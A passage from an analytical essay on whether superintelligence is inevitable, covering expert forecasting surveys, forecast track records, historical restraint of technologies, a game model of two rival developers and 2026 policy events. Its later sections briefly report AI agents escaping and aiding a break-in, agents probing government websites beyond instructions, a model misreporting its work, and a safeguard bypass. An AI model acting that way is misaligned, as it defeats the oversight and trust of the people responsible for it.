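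The companies don't all say AGI is inevitable, either. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as an example of treating AGI as inevitable. But Altman was claiming an ability, which OpenAI could still decide not to use. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", though it might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

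O'Sullivan could reply that such caution is also good for business. But if boasts, warnings and denials all count as bids for power, nothing executives said could count against his theory, which is the same fault Drago found in Mechanize's. His theory also doesn't easily explain people like Hinton, who gave up a job at Google to warn about AI. Critics have interests too, and Drago's arguments deserve the same treatment as Altman's. His company builds AI meant to help people compete with automation, and he tells readers that one of the largest markets in history is "up for grabs".

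### Where the camps part

| Camp | Superintelligence is inevitable | There will be a singularity | Machines will rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists who lead AI companies (Altman, Amodei) | Amodei thinks stopping is unrealistic; Altman doesn't claim that nobody could stop it | Altman: yes, a gradual one. Amodei: very fast progress, but no sudden break | They oppose it |
| Optimists who believe in a law of progress (Kurzweil) | Yes | Yes, around 2045 | People who merge with machines will be in charge |
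| Successionists (Sutton, Faggella) | Sutton: yes | No shared view | Sutton expects AI or AI-augmented people to take over; both men would welcome a good successor |
| Critics who see a choice (Borretti, Lovely, Drago) | No: people can stop it or steer it | No shared view; Borretti expects explosive growth if anyone builds superintelligence | Borretti: yes, if anyone builds it, and it would be a disaster |
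| "Normal technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No: the usual idea of it is incoherent | No: change will take decades | No: people can and should keep control |
| Critics of ideology and power (O’Sullivan, Gebru and Torres) | No: money and repetition make it seem so | They regard it as prophecy | The nearer danger is rule by the companies that own the machines |
| Outright sceptics (Newport) | No: nobody knows how to build it | No good reason to expect one | No, but the attempt could still do harm |

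Some of these disagreements are about values. Faggella and Borretti could agree on every fact about superintelligence and still disagree about whether to build it. The others depend largely on five factual questions:

1. Will AI far exceed the best people in nearly every field, and can anyone say when? Borretti and the optimists think it could happen soon, while Newport doubts that it will happen at all.
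2. Could governments prevent superintelligence, or delay it for a long time, if they wanted to? The Statement on Superintelligence assumes that they could, and Sutton's argument for succession assumes that they couldn't.
3. Once AI does most of the research that improves AI, will progress keep accelerating or run into obstacles? Altman expects it to accelerate, while Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck.
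4. How quickly do better models change medicine, manufacturing and the rest of the economy? Altman's timetable is in years, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is in decades.
5. How many decisions have people already handed to machines, and can they still take them back? Narayanan's crane operator has a hand on the controls, while Musk doubts that anyone will in ten years.

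## How far can the forecasts be trusted?

Optimists and sceptics both appeal to expert opinion, and each side can find a survey that supports its view. The most careful of these surveys is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its members make predictions with specific dates and numbers, and some of those dates have already passed.

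### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

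For a quantity such as a test score, each panellist gives a median, a figure they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Most questions also ask for a low and a high estimate. The institute decides in advance how it will judge each question. It ties part of the panellists' pay to a scoring rule that rewards them most for stating what they really believe. Panellists also write down their reasons, which are at least as useful as the numbers.

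Enthusiasts don't run the panel; Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, expects AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. But only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' lists for the four professions had completed at least one survey. The organisers reweighted the answers to make the participants resemble the original lists, and the main results hardly changed. However, reweighting can't correct for things nobody recorded, such as how interested people already were in AI.

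Profession seems to affect the forecasts less than one might expect. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute compared pairs of professions 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists on the panel are not noticeably more sceptical than people who work in the industry.

### The forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

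For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating nine in ten, and comes close to superintelligence.

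The 2050 date assumes that AGI will come before 2100, and the median expert sees a 20% chance that it won't, so 2050 isn't the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Allowing for that 20% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. Even odds then fall somewhere in the late 2050s, most of a decade after the headline date. This estimate is rough, since the medians come from separate questions.

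The same wave included a question about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans, which is the nearest thing in the survey to a singularity. Most experts therefore don't expect a singularity by 2040, but they don't treat the idea as absurd either. Among people who answered both times, the average expert's expected score rose by 0.2 of a level in nine months, and the average superforecaster's by 0.39.

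### Agreement is not the same as probability

In LEAP's question about AGI, forecasters predict what a panel will say, and the panel could be wrong. The blogger titotal illustrates the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* with a different question, whether AI progress up to 2030 will be "rapid". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that it will be. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and a 20% chance if it weren't. She should then put the probability that the panel will choose "rapid" at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Treating that figure as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by 13 percentage points.

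When people think an event is likely, the error tends to lower their forecasts instead. A panellist who was 95% sure that AGI would arrive this century, but saw a one-in-six chance that her colleagues would refuse to call it AGI, would answer about 79%. Some of the doubt in LEAP's 80% may therefore be about whether the panel would call it AGI.

The institute made a bigger mistake in its first report, in November 2025. It wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. But it had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose that scenario. As one reader pointed out, expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. A pollster who expects that share of the vote may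 be almost certain that the candidate will win.

After Yarrow Bouchard, a forum writer, noticed the problem and titotal took it up, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The institute defended the question itself, saying that it can count votes in 2030 but can't score a private belief about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report didn't depend on it. But one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. Nobody can say what the 23% measures, so neither side should quote it as a forecast. The institute did ask for a probability in Wave 8's AGI question, so that question has only the milder problem.

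### Who answers the survey

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median was 2033, and 73% named 2035 or earlier. Their definition of AGI was in some ways stricter than LEAP's, since it required AI to be able to do more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. It was looser in that AI only had to be capable of this, not already on sale.

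Selection probably explains much of the two-decade gap, which the definitions don't obviously account for. People who expect AGI soon and think it dangerous are the most likely to make a career of AI safety. The organisers then chose whom to invite, and some of their critics complained that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle. The guests have thought about the question far more than most people, and 2033 may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence because their shared views are part of why they were there.

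For years, the standard survey to cite was one that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey is now too old to be much use as a forecast, but it is still the best warning about how much wording can affect the answers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, four times the gap between LEAP's experts and the safety leaders. Since an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, most of that difference seems to come from the phrasing.

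### Predictions that have come due

LEAP's short-range forecasts have mostly been too low. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

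The miss was smaller than it sounds. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved two more. Still, the institute had found in an earlier study that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed.

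A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance allows that it may happen, and one event can't show that they are badly calibrated. Some panellists also gave low figures for the early dates only because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. But the proof refutes some of the reasons others gave. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics at all, and several thought it would require entirely new kinds of AI system.

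The hopeful panellists weren't entirely right either. Many relied on a hint from Google DeepMind that it was close to solving a different problem, about the equations of fluid flow. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI to work independently, so a proof that a person helped to guide may not count. The median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

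The third test uses the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. In April 2026 the record at 80% success was an hour and a half. LEAP's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

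METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The week isn't directly comparable with LEAP's forecast of 3.4 hours, which is for an 80% success rate. METR's best-known figures use a 50% rate, and the horizon at 80% is much shorter. But if the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times what the experts forecast. It would have passed eight hours in October, which the median expert expected to happen in 2030.

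These figures are less exact than they look. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own update, warns that measuring such progress is becoming more difficult. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculations to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is therefore better established than any particular time horizon.

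Even people who follow these trends for a living have underestimated them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours.

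One group of 421 people did well at forecasting AI scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. AI Digest recruited them for its survey, mainly through X and its own newsletter, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed their predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

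| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
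| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters' major error was on revenue. Although they were very bullish, they underestimated it by nearly half, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. They also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry.

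Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as people who expected them later, most of whom still expected them by 2040. LEAP's organisers hope to use short-range accuracy to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve trust, but this first attempt suggests that they may need more than a year of results.

### The optimists' own dates

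Some optimists' forecasts of recent AI progress have held up fairly well, while most other forecasters expected too little. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic: what they promised in six months tended to arrive in 6 to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in this conclusion, though he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

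AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, gives a harsher count. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This count is compatible with Todd's verdict because the website treats a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, whereas Todd asks how late it was. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than sensible ones.

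Elon Musk has the worst record of the well-known optimists. In December 2024 he wrote that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps all humans by 2027 or 2028. He put the chance that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". AI Forecast Ledger marks the 2025 forecast as missed. Musk later moved his date for AGI to the end of 2026. In July 2026, 19 months after the original forecasts, he told The Economist that he guessed AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, or 2031.

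Musk has still been right that AI would improve very fast, and someone who added a few years to his forecasts would have done better than someone who ignored them. But he has never said how to measure the sum of human intelligence, so if he announces in 2031 that AI has passed it, nobody will be able to check.

Ray Kurzweil has at least kept to his prediction that in 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. That date is three years away, and his standard is stricter than LEAP's, which leaves out physical work. LEAP's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so most of its experts would consider his prediction unlikely. If the panel's tendency to underestimate also applies to AGI, the chance of AGI by 2039 is higher than 20%.

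Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up better than his reasons for it. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computing as a human brain by about 2023, which by his estimate meant 20 million billion calculations a second. A top consumer graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and did roughly 80 trillion standard calculations a second, so a dollar bought about 400 times less computing than he had forecast. The card was several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, but that only narrows the gap. He also expected engineers to get the software by scanning brains from the inside, whereas they trained large models on human writing. If he turns out to be right about 2029, it will be partly by luck, because AI will have developed in a way he didn't describe.

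The most detailed forecast from this side is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A scorecard posted two years later graded eight of its predictions. Three were on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in computing and efficiency, and enormous investment, which had exceeded his forecast. AGI by 2027 and a formal US government project to build it were still open. It was too early to grade the two predictions about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

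Aschenbrenner's one clear failure was predicting that freely downloadable models would fade, leaving the United States with a lasting lead. Instead, Chinese models that anyone can download were three to six months behind American ones. The person who scored the predictions runs a website devoted to the scorecard and used AI for much of the research, and some readers thought the verdict "wrong" was too strong. Even so, Aschenbrenner was most accurate when he extended an existing trend and least accurate when he had to guess what rival companies would do. Predicting that superintelligence is inevitable requires both kinds of forecast.

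### What fast progress on tests implies

Most forecasters have been too cautious, so it seems reasonable to move one's own forecasts earlier for anything a computer can check, such as code and proofs. How far to move them is less clear, because the underestimates all come from the same few years and have much the same cause, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes.

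Moving the date for superintelligence takes more than test results, because people who agree about the results disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of two well-known forecasters. Eli Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Erdil also co-wrote the essay that calls full automation inevitable, so he evidently thinks an outcome can be certain even if it is distant.

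A perfect score on most tests shows only that a model can do what the people who wrote the answers could do. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show more, because no person has managed one, but a computer could check it. A superintelligence would also have to excel at tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

METR tried some tasks of that kind in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and AI may improve at them quickly too. But they test skills closer to what a superintelligence would need than another programming test would.

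Company data show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing. Part of the gap may arise because staff tend to give better assistants harder work, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 33. The companies' records of real work are therefore a better guide than test scores to when AI will replace researchers.

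### Why no survey can show that superintelligence is inevitable

LEAP's 80% for AGI before 2100 is high, but it leaves a one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree AGI exists by then, and superintelligence is a further step. Even a higher number wouldn't settle whether AGI is inevitable, because experts' forecasts take into account what they expect governments and companies to do. A panellist might say 99% because she thinks nobody could stop AGI, which would be a belief in strong inevitability, or because she thinks nobody will try, which would be a belief in only the weak kind.

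The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because the company had already released them. Governments can restrict a release much more easily than they can prevent anyone from building the system.

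A more useful survey would ask for the probability of superintelligence twice, once if present policies continue and once if the leading countries have agreed to stop. LEAP already uses paired questions like this. In its ninth wave, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Two such figures for superintelligence would show how much experts think the outcome depends on political choice, though the second would still be an opinion about an agreement that no government has yet tried to enforce.

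## Can the building of superintelligence be stopped?

No government has tried to enforce a ban on superintelligence, so much of the evidence on whether one could work comes from other technologies. The best test is a technology that people wanted and could have built but chose not to. If such cases exist, people don't always build valuable technologies when they can, though AI could still be harder to refuse than any of those were.

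### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has looked for such cases with her colleagues at AI Impacts. Their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harm to others. Restraint should be easier with superintelligence. If it escaped control, it would harm its builders too, so a builder who believed in the danger would have selfish reasons to stop.

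People hold back technologies fairly often. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and a great deal of medical research as examples. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic pressure on them is weaker than most people think. She also mentions penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay came from neglect rather than restraint, but it shows that an enormously valuable invention can go undeveloped for a decade.

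Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, adds military examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has said that his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more study.

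Maas thinks even a long list is probably an undercount, because people remember the weapons that countries built and mostly forget the ones they dropped. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But the list may also include cases that don't belong. Governments dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because of the cost as well as the risk, and cancelling a project because it is too expensive is weak evidence that people can refuse a technology they want. Maas finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion behind only a few of the decisions, and only those few count against strong inevitability.

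### Cloning, geoengineering and the bomb

Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. No worldwide treaty forbids human cloning. Countries with very different cultures separately came to much the same view, which Grace finds striking because she thinks altering human reproduction could make a country more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, the Chinese authorities imprisoned him, even though his work had given China a lead.

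Mechanize has a good answer, which is that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. A cloned genius would need twenty years to grow up. Also, most attempts to clone animals fail, so the first attempts on people would probably produce dead or sick children, and governments had little reason to accept that. AI companies, by contrast, can sell a better model within months of training it.

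Geoengineering is a harder test because far more money is at stake. It means deliberately trying to cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the idea dates from 1974, and scientists treated it as taboo until 2006. Researchers have written many papers on it since then, but small campaign groups have stopped even modest outdoor experiments. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but the experiments they block are needed to show this.

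A few scientists and activists have held back geoengineering, which might be worth trillions. But everyone would benefit from a cooler planet and no company could charge for it, so it is unclear who was tempted to go ahead. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

Governments themselves wanted nuclear weapons, and attempts to prevent the technology failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. A treaty, inspections and sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building them, even though it is poor and isolated.

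Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went better than people expected at the time. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Borretti writes in *On Inevitability* that the spread of the bomb must once have looked far more inevitable than superintelligence does now, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted nuclear weapons.

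| Technology | Who gains, and when | How easily outsiders can detect it | Who could do it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | A few people, after decades | Hard in the laboratory, easier once a child exists | Many laboratories | No confirmed case |
| Geoengineering | Everyone, within months or years | Easy at full scale | Many countries | Little beyond research |
| Nuclear weapons | The country that has them, at once | Fairly easy: large plants, and tests that shake the ground | Several dozen countries | Nine countries have them |
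| Advanced AI | The developer, within months, at every stage | Easy to find the data centres, hard to tell what they are doing | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Undecided |

Profit looks like a bigger obstacle to stopping AI than to stopping any of the others. AI promises a military advantage, as the bomb did, but it also earns money throughout its development. Maas thought in 2022 that restraint was easier when a project was far from producing anything useful, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and that AI mostly lacked these features. Public dislike has become easier to find since then, as the poll released with the Statement on Superintelligence shows.

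An agreement to stop superintelligence would probably need fewer countries than one to stop nuclear weapons. A treaty between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading AI developers, whereas dozens of countries could have built a nuclear bomb. This advantage will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

Detection is somewhere in between. Satellites can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. There is also less room for failure, because a single AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one. In that case, a treaty that left nine countries with superintelligence, as the nuclear treaty has left nine with nuclear weapons, would have failed completely.

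### Two developers who fear each other

None of these cases quite matches the position of two rivals who fear both the technology and each other. In a small example of their problem, developers A and B each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

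Suppose at first that building is safe. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that many people see in the race between America and China.

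Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a chance p of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 10. If the rival holds back, building is worth 4 − 10p on average and holding back is still worth 3, so holding back is better once p exceeds 10%. If the rival builds, A faces the same risk whether or not it builds too. Building is then worth 1 − 10p on average and holding back is worth −10p, so building remains better by 1, however large p is.

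Above 10%, then, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Neither gains by building while the other holds back, or by holding back while the other builds. Two equally sensible developers could therefore both build or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The example shows how much they need to trust each other. Let t be the probability A assigns to B holding back. By holding back, A gains 10p − 1 if B does the same, and loses 1 if B builds. Holding back is better for A when t(10p − 1) > 1 − t, which simplifies to t > 1/(10p).

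A needs less trust in B when the risk of disaster is higher. A has to be more than 80% sure of B if the risk is 12.5%, more than 50% sure if it is 20%, and more than 20% sure if it is 50%.

Inspections matter because they raise t. They wouldn't have to be perfect, as long as they caught a cheat before it finished. If building superintelligence in secret took a year and inspectors reliably noticed within three months, the honest side would have nine months to protest, threaten or start building too. Knowing this, the other side would have less reason to cheat. An agreement would probably have to limit computing power, since inspectors can measure the size of a data centre more easily than the intelligence of the systems inside it. The limit would have to be tightened regularly, because engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

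Even if both sides are honest, they may still build if they disagree about the risk. If A puts the risk at 30% and B puts it at 5%, B will build even if it is certain that A won't. Knowing this, A should build too. For both to stop, each has to believe that the other is afraid of the risk, and inspectors can't check that.

The numbers are invented, and the example makes the doubtful assumption that two builders are no more dangerous than one. If each project instead carries a separate 20% risk, the combined risk is 36%. By joining in, A then adds 16 percentage points of risk and loses 1.6 on average to gain 1, so A should hold back even though B is building. Whether the second project adds danger depends on what sort of disaster people expect. If the trouble is that nobody knows how to control such a machine, a second attempt is another chance for things to go wrong, but A would not prevent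 the disaster by abstaining if B's machine is bound to take over the world as soon as it works.

Grace analyzed a similar set of games with other numbers and also found that, with a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds, each player should copy the other. She then tried a more detailed model in which developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of the benefit of one side's safety work passes to its rival. In one version, AI that escapes control has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is racing as fast as it can. The best choice is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a safer victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one of your own. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, but they do show that being in a race isn't by itself a reason to go faster.

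### Restraint and momentum in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed that it could quickly take a model away from its users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received at 5.21 pm, that barred all foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners on the company's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans.

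Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic meant this as a complaint, but it also suggests that a government that wanted to halt releases already has a way to do it.

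The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again, and the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations. The order never forbade Anthropic to train something more powerful.

OpenAI has temporarily stopped training twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources into safety after the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It paused again in late September, when it emerged that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again in future, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government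 sites*.

Days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision was costly for a company in a close race, and nobody forced OpenAI to make it. But OpenAI said it would turn to the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. One of those, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

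Some of the people building these systems would like to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been very hard to control in tests, and that many employees no longer think anyone can release them safely. Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but neither company denied there was a problem. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back" even if doing so hurt the company.

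A company that keeps a model internal has still built it, and as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Secrecy may also make an agreement harder to reach. Rivals can test a public model but have to guess what a secret one can do, and a developer who suspects that the other side is further ahead than it admits has less reason to hold back.

Most of the restraint in 2026 applied to releasing models, as does LEAP's forecast of a 50% chance of a government restriction by 2030. OpenAI's pauses and the delays to one model's early training that Anthropic mentioned to Mills are better evidence that developers can stop building. But these lasted weeks or months, and rivals were free to continue.

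Some of those rivals are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models from companies that keep theirs closed. If the leaders paused for longer than that, and nobody else did, the followers could catch up with what the leaders sell today. The leaders' secret models would still be ahead, and the followers might slow down without a leader to imitate. But nobody can recall a downloadable model once people have copied it onto their own machines, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it ran on computers the company controlled.

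Developers also have financial reasons to continue. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) expects the construction of data centres to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Investors who have paid for it will resist a ban, and some employees told Mills they fear that executives will put profit before safety. This pressure has limits, because the data centres could still earn money by running today's models. A ban on superintelligence would, however, disappoint investors who are counting on something much better.

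In September, Condon reported that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Sam Altman later praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. This is what we would expect from the two-developer example, though critics could also call it public relations. A company that thinks the danger is serious, but expects its rivals to build anyway, will keep building and ask someone to stop everyone at once.

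### What the new laws and agreements require

A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 comes closest to stopping everybody. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

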